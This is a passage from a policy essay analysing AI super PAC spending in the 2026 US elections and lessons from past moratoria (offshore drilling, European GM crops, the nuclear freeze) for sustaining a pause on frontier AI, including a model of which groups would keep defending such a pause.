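The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier AI developers to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Leading the Future promised to stop him, and warned in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

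Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups favoring stricter AI rules spent about $19 million for him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Together, this was more than a third of the AI super PAC money in Gage's total. Bores finished second in a five-person race. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote and had support from a $10 million contribution by former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

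The result didn't give Leading the Future the policy it wanted. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centers. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them. He has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The attacks may have helped, but $19 million of advertising in his favor would also raise an obscure candidate's support, and nobody can know how he would have done without it. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead Public First, called Bores's loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory because it had shown how much money AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich,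 who runs a technology trade group, dismissed this as an attempt to spin a failure.

Carson has a point about intimidation. If Leading the Future had beaten Bores cheaply and without opposition, other legislators would have had good reason to avoid AI bills. Instead, it learned that an attack could bring its target more than twice what the group spent. Politico reported that the group was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again. But Public First's allies spent over 40% of their money for the whole election on a candidate who lost, and they couldn't afford to do that for every legislator who proposes restricting AI.

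### Brockman's withdrawn donation

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They gave the first $25 million, but at the end of September 2026, after a revolt among OpenAI employees, Greg Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the rest. He said the donation had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages about the dispute.

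OpenAI's employees are far fewer than the millions of workers who fear for their jobs, but they are much better placed to act. They share a workplace and an internal messaging system, and they have skills their employer would struggle to replace. Their objections to one donation kept $25 million from Leading the Future, nearly as much as the pro-industry groups spent on candidates in the whole election.

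The protest probably didn't change any election results. Leading the Future finished the campaign with over $20 million unspent, so it evidently had more money than promising ways to use it. The employees were objecting to political spending by their company's president, which is very different from asking the company to stop training models. Many of them own OpenAI shares, and most of their jobs depend on new models.

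The loss added to Leading the Future's troubles with donors. The group received no new contributions in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another early donor, said Conway regretted giving.

### What the November results prove

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had primaries still to come, according to CNBC. But many of these contests were never close. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* describes two Texas Republicans who won outright after the network spent about $1.26 million on them combined. Supporting likely winners can earn a politician's gratitude, but the win rate is weak evidence of how much the money influenced the results.

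The general election was a harder test, and the big networks mostly avoided it. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some of Leading the Future's late spending hardly fitted its purpose, including $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

Leading the Future's candidates lost all three races that Gage classes as competitive. They were the Republicans Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Public First backed candidates from both parties. The four Democrats Gage names all won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

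A candidate's party predicts these results better than their position on AI. Leading the Future also backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida's 25th district, and he beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Across both networks, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so most of these races would probably have ended the same way without the networks' support.

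Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the most impressive record. Each targeted candidates it considered too friendly to the industry, and all 11 lost. But both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so only ten different people lost, and nine were Republicans. Suppose each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without these groups' advertisements. If the races were independent, all nine would lose with a probability of

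0.8⁹ ≈ 13%.

The real chance would be higher, because a national swing affects many races at once. So a perfect record isn't strong evidence that the advertisements worked.

The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, whose defeat is harder to explain by a swing against Republicans. His loss may be the best evidence that campaigning against a candidate's AI record can work, although many other things can affect a single House race. Some Democrats had warned Guardrails Alliance that attacking Democrats could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

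In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. This conflicts with research by the polling firm Blue Rose, reported in June, which ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. The exit poll asked about AI directly, which makes any subject seem more important than it does in a list of 39. It also combined AI with data centers, so some voters who gave that answer may have been thinking mainly of their electricity bills. Public anger had also grown over the summer.

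Candidates encouraged that connection. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger over data centers helped shape key races, and voters also opposed data centers in almost every local ballot measure.

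The two biggest AI networks largely avoided AI in their television and digital advertisements, as Curi (2026) points out in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*. A voter who saw one of these ads might have learned about a candidate's military service or views on immigration, so the result can't show whether voters wanted stricter AI rules.

Leading the Future answered its critics by saying that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Before the vote, it had argued that any AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so people serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

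That argument suits a group that wants weak rules, but its arithmetic is right and also applies to a pause. Democrats won control of Congress without winning 60 Senate seats, so they would still need Republican votes. Public First had backed Republicans who might provide those votes, but most of them lost.

### What the winners campaigned for

None of the prominent winners backed by pro-safety groups appears to have campaigned for a halt to training more capable models. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, came closest. He called AI "the existential crisis of our time" and proposed a cabinet-level agency to regulate it, along with bans on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Like the ban SAG-AFTRA endorsed, his proposals could still allow more capable models that fell short of superintelligence.

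*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that El-Sayed won even though Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI conservative group, spent about $1 million to support his opponent. A candidate can therefore call for a ban on superintelligence and win a Senate race in a closely divided state. But El-Sayed also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, and he ran in a very good year for Democrats, so his victory doesn't show how many of his voters wanted the ban.

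The other winners promised less. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in San Francisco, is known for bills that make frontier developers disclose their safety practices. Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican in Colorado. He had sponsored a 2024 state law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and neither that kind of law nor Wiener's disclosure rules stop a company from training a more capable model.

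The elections therefore don't show whether voters would reward or punish a candidate who supported a pause. Weingarten called for a pause four weeks after the vote. By then Guardrails Alliance had spent much of the union's money helping to defeat candidates over their ties to the AI industry.

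## What became of the supporters of earlier moratoria

Defending a halt for years is harder than winning a vote. Supporters of an AI pause have not yet had to do it, but supporters of some earlier moratoria have. American opponents of offshore drilling persuaded Congress to ban new leases off parts of the coast for 27 years in a row, and European opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops stopped new approvals for almost six. The American campaign to freeze nuclear weapons drew far bigger crowds than either but never won a binding freeze.

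### Offshore drilling

In 1969, an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and fouled the beaches. When the Carter administration planned to lease waters farther north in the late 1970s, Richard Charter, a graphic designer who lived on the Sonoma coast, printed flyers. He recalls in Earth Alert's *Transcript of Video Interview with Richard Charter* (2012) that 2,000 people joined his group in about 60 days. In 1980, a group of coastal counties hired him to organize local governments against drilling, telling him they knew it was impossible but wanted him to try.

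The next year, President Reagan's interior secretary, James Watt, revived leasing plans that his predecessor had dropped. The counties turned to their members of Congress, and Congress stopped him by adding a line to the Interior Department's annual spending bill that barred it from spending money to prepare or hold lease sales off northern California. According to the Office of Congressman Gene Taylor's *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling*, nearly all of California's representatives, from both parties, supported the ban, a Republican Senate passed it and Reagan signed it.

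Other coastal states soon asked for the same protection. The acreage figures in the table come from Hagerty (2010), *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*.

| Fiscal year | Acres Congress closed to leasing |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 35 million |
| 1984 | 54 million |
| 1985 | 45 million |
| 1986–88 | 8 million |
| 1989 | 33 million |
| 1990 | 84 million |

The area under moratorium shrank in the mid-1980s because Congress tried to replace the California ban with a deal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Alaska, California put up a fight on Interior's offshore oil plans* describes a preliminary agreement in July 1985 to close all but 150 of 6,400 tracts off California for the rest of the century. The new interior secretary, Donald Hodel, backed away from it after oil companies lobbied him. The area grew again after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989.

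The 1985 deal also nearly split the coalition, since it would have spared most of northern California but opened waters off Orange County, in the south. Huntington Beach had been an oil town for half a century and still earned about $2 million a year from oil, but its council voted 5 to 1 against more offshore drilling. Local officials also invited coastal property developers to a strategy meeting. William Dannemeyer, a congressman who favored drilling, was unimpressed. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Hodel Says He May Press for More Oil Drilling, Not Less*, 1985) that he thought only about 3 million of California's 23 million people lived within 1,000 feet of the ocean. Olson's theory suggests that this small number was a strength for the opponents of drilling. Those 3 million had views, property and businesses to protect, while the other 20 million would hardly have noticed the extra oil.

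The same kinds of people were still defending the ban long afterwards. In 1995, a House subcommittee voted 7 to 6 to lift it, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *House Votes to Lift U.S. OCS Leasing Moratoria* (1995), but the full committee restored it by a wide margin. Three years later, officials from North Carolina and Florida appeared at the House Committee on Resources' *Oversight Hearing on Outer Continental Shelf Oil and Gas Leasing* (1998). Representative Walter Jones, a North Carolina Republican, testified that tourists had spent more than $400 million the year before in Dare County, where 52% of jobs depended on them. If drilling had put even a tenth of that spending at risk, the stake for each of the county's roughly 30,000 residents would have been over $1,300 a year, more than four times the one-time $300 in the first illustration of Olson's theory.

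Members of Congress retired, but their successors represented the same coastal areas. In 2006, 25 years after the first ban, members from Florida and California again led its defense (The Washington Times, 2006), and the House voted 217 to 203 to keep it.

The coalition also had dependable funding. The counties employed Charter as a consultant for nearly 25 years, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. A county pays for such work with taxes, so its residents can't leave the cost to their neighbors. A county can still free-ride on the others, but the sums are small enough that this hardly matters. Marin County's *Marin Poised to Strengthen Opposition to Offshore Drilling* (2026) puts its recent contribution at $29,000.

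Some supporters later changed their position. In 1985, Alaska's governor wanted to delay leasing in Bristol Bay, a rich fishing ground, for at least ten years, and commercial fishing and Native groups threatened to sue. Congress later added the bay to the ban, then removed it in 2003 at the request of Alaska's delegation.

### Why the drilling ban lapsed

The spending bill expired each September 30, and the ban expired with it. Supporters therefore had to win every year, while the oil industry, which opposed every renewal, needed to win only once. Charter remembers some committee votes that he won by a single vote. Suppose supporters had a 97% chance of success each year. Their chance of winning all 26 renewals would have been

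0.97²⁶ ≈ 45%.

Yearly renewal also helped supporters, because it gave them a fixed date to organize around and meant that a president could stop the ban only by vetoing the Interior Department's whole budget. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush also banned leasing in many of the same waters by executive order, and President Clinton later extended that order to 2012.

Both the executive and legislative bans on offshore drilling ended in 2008, when gasoline reached $4 a gallon. By September, 7 in 10 Americans wanted to lift the ban, according to polls cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *Face-off ahead on offshore drilling ban* (2008). The Public Policy Institute of California's *Californians and the Environment* (2008) reported that even in California, 51% favored more drilling off the coast, up ten percentage points in a year. President George W. Bush lifted the executive ban in July.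 The Democrats who controlled Congress hoped to keep part of the legislative ban, but the White House threatened to veto any spending bill that contained it.

Bush's veto threat used the supporters' own tactic against them. A veto would have left the government without money during a financial crisis and a few weeks before an election, and the ban would have expired anyway, so the Democrats gave up. If the ban had been a law without an end date, its opponents would have needed the votes to repeal it. A longer ban for waters near Florida's Gulf coast, which Congress had passed in 2006 to last until 2022, survived.

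Lifting the ban could not have brought gasoline prices down quickly. Associated Press reporter Andrew Taylor (2008) noted in *Democrats to let offshore drilling ban expire* that even lease sales were not imminent. But drivers were angry about prices, and the ban was easy to blame. The oil had also become more valuable. At the 1998 hearing, the chairman cited an estimate that the closed waters held the equivalent of four billion barrels, worth $60 billion at that year's price of $15 a barrel. At about $100 a barrel in September 2008, it was worth $400 billion.

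In *End of an Era*, the environmental group NRDC blamed the defeat on an oil industry publicity campaign that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The campaign may have helped, but the industry had fought the ban for 27 years, and the new factor was the price of gasoline.

Supporters lost the ban, but the federal government has issued no leases off the Pacific coast since 1984, according to KQED's *California and Offshore Drilling*. One reason is that Charter and his allies had never relied on Congress alone. More than 20 cities and counties had passed ordinances that ban onshore oil facilities or require a public vote on them, and a company that can't bring its oil ashore has little reason to bid for a lease. Supporters had also won marine sanctuaries where drilling is illegal. Public opinion turned against drilling again after the Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, when the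 Public Policy Institute of California (2010) found that only 36% of Californians favored more drilling off their coast.

Businesses that depend on the coast also stayed organized. Oceana's *Grassroots Opposition to Offshore Drilling and Exploration in the Atlantic Ocean* mentions an alliance representing 59,000 businesses and 500,000 fishing families on the East Coast. Florida has also kept opposing drilling, although doing so costs it money. The National Association of Counties' *Gulf counties receive more than $92 million in revenue sharing* reports that the federal government shares more than $460 million in offshore revenue for fiscal 2026 with the four other Gulf states and their coastal counties, while Florida's counties get none because of the state's moratorium.

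When the second Trump administration proposed new leases off California in 2025, Santa Cruz County hired Charter again, 45 years after his first appointment. Twelve of the state's 15 coastal counties had joined the revived coalition by the time Lookout Santa Cruz reported on it. San Luis Obispo County started paying into the coalition in August 2026 (Rajagopal, 2026, *SLO County pays into renewed statewide coalition to combat offshore oil drilling*).

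### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union began approving GM crops in 1996 and had authorized 18 plant varieties by the end of 1998. Tiberghien and Papic describe how policy then turned against the crops amid strong public concern and campaigns by environmental groups. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth led the campaigns, which benefited from their timing because mad cow disease had just destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. In June 1999, France, Greece, Italy, Denmark and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply.

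No law imposed this halt. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve a crop when national governments deadlocked, but for years it chose not to.

Supermarkets joined for commercial reasons. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and within about a year most of its large rivals had promised to do the same. Sainsbury's had been selling paste made from GM tomatoes since 1996. A chain that kept GM ingredients risked losing worried customers to one that didn't, and it gained little from keeping them because shoppers couldn't taste any difference. Each supermarket therefore had its own reason to drop GM ingredients, whatever the others did about the law.

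Farmers were divided. In France, José Bové and other members of the Confédération paysanne, a small farmers' union, destroyed GM maize. Organic growers feared that pollen from neighboring fields would contaminate their crops and cost them sales. But farmers in Spain planted about 60,000 acres of insect-resistant maize in 2002, almost the only GM crop grown in the EU, according to BioCentury's *No end in sight on GMO ban* (2003). Livestock farmers across Europe relied on imported GM soybeans, which the EU had approved before the halt and continued to allow. Few farmers had to give up anything they were already using, and higher yields were worth less to them while the EU was paying farmers to leave land idle.

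After five years, the environmental groups were still active and national environment ministers were still opposed. The EU was writing the new rules one law at a time, which kept the campaigners busy. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, describes large campaigns by industry and environmental groups over every law. Greenpeace funded its campaigning from donations, while Friends of the Earth's European office received part of its budget from the European Commission. Both groups worked on many other subjects, so they could keep a few people on GM crops even when the public had lost interest.

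The halt ended on May 19, 2004, when the Commission approved a sweet corn made by the Swiss company Syngenta (Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*). The new labeling rules had just taken effect, so the governments had what they had asked for in 1999. The United States, Canada and Argentina had also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Europe was blocking their exports without scientific grounds, and in 2006 the WTO ruled largely in their favor.

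Very little changed in the shops or the fields. Food with more than a trace of GM ingredients now needed a label, and supermarkets didn't want to stock labelled food. Several countries also had their own bans on crops the EU had approved, some dating from 1997. National ministers refused to lift those bans in June 2005, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology. France banned the main GM maize in 2008 and Germany followed in 2009, ten years after the five governments' announcement. A 2015 law let countries ban GM crops without having to argue that they were unsafe, and 17 countries used it to ban them throughout their territory.

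Meanwhile, opponents of the halt had become weaker. As many as a quarter of European universities and public institutes doing GM research dropped projects, according to a *Nature Biotechnology* report reposted by GMWatch as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012. Fewer people in Europe now stood to gain from growing GM crops. The offshore ban did not weaken its opponents in this way, because the oil stayed in the ground and oil companies could return for it when the price rose.

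Supermarkets kept their promises to avoid GM products only while doing so was cheap. By 2013, non-GM soybeans had become scarce, and Tesco, Sainsbury's and two other British chains stopped guaranteeing that their poultry had eaten no GM feed. They continued to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand food, which cost them much less. Meat from animals raised on GM feed needs no label, so most customers wouldn't have noticed the change.

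### The nuclear freeze

In 1980, the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, her institute published it jointly with a Quaker organization and two other religious peace groups. They planned to win over peace groups first and then larger organizations. That November, 59 Massachusetts towns voted for a freeze.

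The nuclear freeze movement peaked on June 12, 1982, when between 750,000 and 1 million people gathered in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. Even the lower figure is about 750 times the largest estimate for PauseAI UK's march in November 2026. Major churches, unions and the Democratic Party backed the freeze, and at least 70% of the public supported it in polls (*Nuclear Protest Movements*). That fall, voters approved it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one.

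The New York rally is the closest thing to a test of PauseAI UK's idea that a million marchers could force a government to negotiate. Reagan had announced new arms talks the month before, so the movement may well have helped bring them about. But a politician can satisfy part of a crowd just by starting to negotiate, and those talks didn't produce a treaty until 1991. A separate treaty banned American and Soviet medium-range land-based missiles in 1987, five years after the rally, but both countries continued to build other nuclear weapons.

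The movement then shrank quickly, and by 1985, five years after Forsberg's proposal, it had lost most of its momentum. In 1983 Reagan promised a defense against missiles, which gave frightened voters another kind of hope. Media attention declined after that year, and Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states in the 1984 presidential election. The International Disarmament Institute also blames internal organizational problems.

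The nuclear freeze campaign's organization outlasted its large demonstrations. In 1987 it merged with SANE, an older antinuclear group, and the combined organization took the name Peace Action in 1993 (EBSCO). Ten years after the freeze proposal, the organization still had a national office with staff and dues-paying members, much as Taylor's account of the women's movement would predict. The campaign had relied largely on small donations and grants from small foundations, while the MacArthur Foundation's money went mostly to research and training.

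The Nation's *Remembering June 12* suggests that the antinuclear movement weakened partly because it had succeeded, since people relaxed once the superpowers began to negotiate seriously. The same thing had happened twenty years earlier to SANE, which was founded in 1957, when many Americans feared radioactive fallout from weapons tests. After a 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, SANE's membership fell faster, according to EBSCO's history of the group.

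The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force. It survived the loss of its activists because the American and Soviet governments could continue testing underground and had little reason to break it. An agreement doesn't always need a mass movement to defend it, at least if the people it restricts have an acceptable alternative.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The earlier moratoria differ from a pause on frontier AI in how visible the harm was, what people gave up, and what foreign competitors could gain.

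| Case | Visible harm | Gains forgone | Foreign competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore drilling | Oil on beaches, most famously in 1969 and 1989 | Small for most people until fuel prices rose | Weak, since other countries couldn't take American oil |
| GM crops | No proven harm to health | Small for shoppers, larger for seed companies and some farmers | Mostly trade complaints |
| Nuclear freeze | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Weapons contracts and the jobs they paid for | Central, but the freeze would have bound both sides |
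| Pause on frontier AI | Real incidents, but no catastrophe | Better models for users, and growth for AI companies | Strong, since countries outside the pause could take the lead |

Opponents of GM crops did well without any proven victims, which should encourage people who worry that a pause on AI can't win support before a catastrophe. But European shoppers gave up almost nothing by going without GM crops. People would notice the lack of better AI models much more, particularly if another country had them. Those models could also become more valuable during a pause, as offshore oil did, and a recession might increase support for resuming AI development, as $4 gasoline did for drilling.

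Hagerty records that advocates of drilling argued that the United States should not fall behind other countries that were opening their waters. The argument was weak, because a country that waits can still drill later. Europe could likewise have bought American seeds whenever it changed its mind. A country that paused AI alone might not catch up so easily, and its rivals might gain military power as well as sales. The nuclear freeze also involved a military rival, but its supporters wanted both sides to stop at the same time, and satellites could count missile silos. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what a data center is being used to train.

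In every case where a halt took effect, the restricted side could also continue its work elsewhere. Oil companies drilled in the western and central Gulf of Mexico, seed companies sold to farmers in North and South America, and the superpowers tested their bombs underground. A worldwide pause would let AI companies keep selling their existing models but would deliberately stop them from training better ones anywhere. They would therefore have more reason to fight it than the oil companies had to fight the drilling ban, which lasted 27 years partly because the companies had plenty of drilling to do elsewhere.

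## Which groups would stay engaged through a long pause

Coastal counties kept defending the drilling ban because it protected beaches and businesses they still had. A pause on AI would give only some groups a similar lasting reason to defend it, and which groups those are would depend on what it forbids.

### Three pause designs

A training-only pause would stop companies only from training models more capable than existing ones. People could still adjust existing models with a little extra training, improve the software around them and reorganize companies to use them, according to the forum post *How much benefit does a pause pace cost us*.

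A pause with deployment limits would also restrict the sale and use of existing models. For example, it might require employers to give notice before replacing staff with AI, or bar companies from selling song generators trained on unlicensed music.

A pause with a building ban would keep both of those restrictions and also stop construction of new AI data centers. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that safety work at the leading companies helps for at most a couple of years before openly available models catch up. A shortage of computers would slow both the leading companies and the developers trailing them.

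### A rule for staying engaged

A group has reason to stay active in any year when

V > C + S,

where V is what the group gains that year by defending the pause, C is the cost of acting, and S is the best side payment anyone offers it to stop. V is smaller than the whole value of the pause to the group, because the pause might survive without the group's help or fall in spite of it. It equals the value of the pause multiplied by the difference the group makes to the chance of keeping it.

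Suppose, using invented figures, that a union of voice actors is defending a training-only pause. Without the pause, better models would reduce its members' income by $50 million in the first year and $250 million in the fifth. By the tenth year, existing models do much of the work anyway, so the pause protects only $100 million. The union thinks its campaign raises the pause's chance of surviving by ten percentage points each year. The campaign costs $2 million a year, and employers offer $12 million a year for the union's health fund if it stops campaigning.

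| Year | Income protected | Value of defending the pause | Cost plus side payment | Union's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50M | $5M | $14M | Take the money |
| 5 | $250M | $25M | $14M | Defend the pause |
| 10 | $100M | $10M | $14M | Take the money |

Without the employers' offer, the union would defend the pause in all three years. It would also refuse the offer in the first year if the pause limited deployment and so protected another $100 million of income from existing models. Defending the pause would then be worth $15 million.

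A determined buyer could still win the union over in year five. In the first illustration of Olson's theory, a restriction cost one AI company $20 billion. If the union's departure made repeal ten percentage points more likely, it would be worth

10% × $20 billion = $2 billion

to that company, 80 times what the union gains by staying. AI companies could outbid almost any group that defends a pause only for its members' income. But each company would rather a competitor paid, which is Olson's problem again, and the union may doubt that the payments would continue once the pause was gone.

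### The rule applied to six groups

The entries in the next three tables are judgments, made assuming that a pause starts in 2027 and no AI catastrophe happens during it. "Yes" means the group would probably still be spending money or effort to defend the pause, and "perhaps" means it might or might not.

**Training-only pause**

| Group | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
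| Safety funders | Yes: their grants are still running | Yes: the largest fortune doesn't depend on new models | Perhaps: the main donors may have given most of it away |
| Activist networks | Yes: this is the law they wanted | Yes: a small core costs little to keep going | Yes: belief and friendship hold the core together |
| Data center opponents | No: developers still propose sites | No: a town can still win by moving a site elsewhere | No: the pause has done nothing about noise |
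| Copyright companies | No: they lose their training fees | Perhaps: the sales they save exceed the lost fees | Perhaps: they gain more, but a new license could match it |
| Creative unions | No: film contracts settle AI terms until 2030 | Perhaps: the pause now protects more work | No: existing models may have cut membership |
| Worried workers | No: most have no union | No: existing models still cost jobs | No: many have changed jobs or retired |

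**Pause with deployment limits**

| Group | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety funders | Yes: their grants are still running | Perhaps: donors with AI shares have lost more | Perhaps: the main donors may have given most of their money away |
| Activist networks | Yes: they want at least this much | Yes: they have violations to look for | Yes: the core remains |
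| Data center opponents | No: the limits don't move a planned site | No: weaker demand leaves fewer sites to fight | No: most local groups have disbanded |
| Copyright companies | Yes: limits on rival products protect sales at once | Perhaps: AI companies offer licenses for approved products | No: they now earn money from those products |
| Creative unions | Yes: the limits protect present jobs | Yes: contract talks have revived the issue | Yes: working members still pay dues |
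| Worried workers | Perhaps: they gain, but few can organize | Perhaps: existing unions defend the rules | Perhaps: workers would miss rules they rely on |

**Pause with a building ban**

| Group | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety funders | Yes: their grants are still running | Perhaps: chip and cloud shares have fallen too | Perhaps: the main donors may have given most of their money away |
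| Activist networks | Yes: local groups march with them | Yes: construction is easy to watch for | Yes: the core remains |
| Data center opponents | Yes: the ban stops the project next door | Perhaps: they have nothing to fight unless repeal is near | Perhaps: a repeal bill would revive some groups |
| Copyright companies | Yes: the deployment limits protect sales | Perhaps: AI companies offer licenses | No: they earn money from licensed products |
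| Creative unions | Yes: the deployment limits protect jobs | Perhaps: construction unions press them to give way | Perhaps: that pressure continues |
| Worried workers | Perhaps: office workers gain and builders lose | Perhaps: unions remain split | Perhaps: builders have found other work, but few office workers are organized |

The entries for activists have the best evidence, because the National Woman's Party and the nuclear freeze campaign both kept a core of members after public interest fell. The entries for funders are based on Coefficient's sources of money and MacArthur's exit from nuclear security. For local opponents, the November ballot measures show how strongly people resist a nearby project, and the drilling coalition suggests that opposition can revive when the threat returns.

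The copyright entries combine real licensing deals with the invented accounts of one large owner, so their timing is a guess. The union entries draw on current contracts and the musicians' recording ban. The evidence on workers is the weakest, because surveys record their fears but rarely how they act on them. The labor entries leave out the teachers' union, whose president already wants a pause.

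Nobody has data on a ten-year AI pause, so the last column is the least reliable. Forecasts of this kind are also rarely checked. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built *GPS-BENCH*, a test for predictions about whom a policy helps or harms, partly because researchers rarely compare policy simulations with what actually happened.

### Detaching partners one at a time

The campaign to override state AI laws shows how industry's allies might divide a coalition. After Congress twice rejected preemption, President Trump promised in his December 2025 order on state AI laws to protect children, copyrights and communities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) says the White House plan published in March follows the "5 Cs" of its adviser David Sacks: child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. The list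 covers several of the groups that defeated preemption in 2025 but leaves out the people worried about catastrophe.

Brad Carson of Public First thinks these promises are hollow. In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026), he objects that the plan leaves artists' claims to the courts and relies on a non-binding pledge by companies to cover their data centers' power costs. Yet SAG-AFTRA supported the plan. Senator Blackburn has drafted her own single federal rulebook that would protect creators' intellectual property, and in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* she counts advocates for the creative community among its supporters. A promise in a bill can evidently win a group's support without costing AI companies anything.

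**Rights holders.** AI companies couldn't pay new training fees during a pause, but they could sign licenses that start paying when training resumes. A publisher due $100 million that day would have a strong reason to want the pause to end.

Studios that already bargain with unions over health insurance and digital replicas would benefit from better AI tools, so they could ask the unions to stay silent on AI training as part of the same deal.

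**Workers.** Employers could guarantee jobs for a few years, which would cost little if they planned no layoffs anyway. AI companies can't make that promise to most of the people who fear AI, because they don't employ them. Anthropic has instead proposed wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger social safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Wage insurance usually tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If the government paid for it, AI companies could calm workers without spending much of their own money.

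Data center developers already make large offers to towns. One developer in Maryland offered a $110 million package that included a $30 million elementary school, according to Tom's Hardware's *Maryland data center developers offer residents biggest-ever US community benefits package*. Some places accept such offers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) analyzes eight signed agreements of this type.

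Residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, have been harder to persuade. In June 2026, NorthPoint Development wrote to every household there promising a $10,000 "grant" tied to its data center project, and many still said no (TechSpot, *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000*, 2026). The offer totals $45 million, according to *Everyone in a Pennsylvania town gets $10K if data center is built* (Herzlich, 2026). A retired teacher who lives near the site expected to lose more than $10,000 on his house. Others suspected a bribe, or feared that the data center would speed up AI and destroy jobs.

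Equal checks are an inefficient way to buy consent because people who live miles away get as much as the neighbors who will campaign against the project. NorthPoint could probably afford to pay the neighbors more. The projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 averaged about $1.5 billion, and $45 million is 3% of that. But a larger check wouldn't satisfy residents who object to AI itself or who took the first offer as an insult.

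Each partner that leaves can make the next one cheaper for companies to win over. Suppose that other partners have left and the voice actors' union now thinks it can change the pause's chance of survival by only two percentage points. In year five, defending the pause would be worth $5 million to the union instead of $25 million. Since campaigning costs the union $2 million, it would accept an offer of just over $3 million to leave, down from $23 million. Companies could therefore start with the partners who would accept the least, then offer the others less once the pause looked doomed.

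### Groups that want the pause itself

PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute and some safety funders would be hard to buy off with money, because they want a lower risk of catastrophe. The teachers' union may belong with them, if its members agree with Weingarten. A weaker safety law is the offer most likely to divide these groups.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, slow the use of AI to improve AI, and govern the pace of frontier development. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A funder who thinks careful companies can build safe AI might settle for such a law and consider it a success.

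Even a committed supporter of a pause might give up on it because of what another country did. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how to slow AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China.

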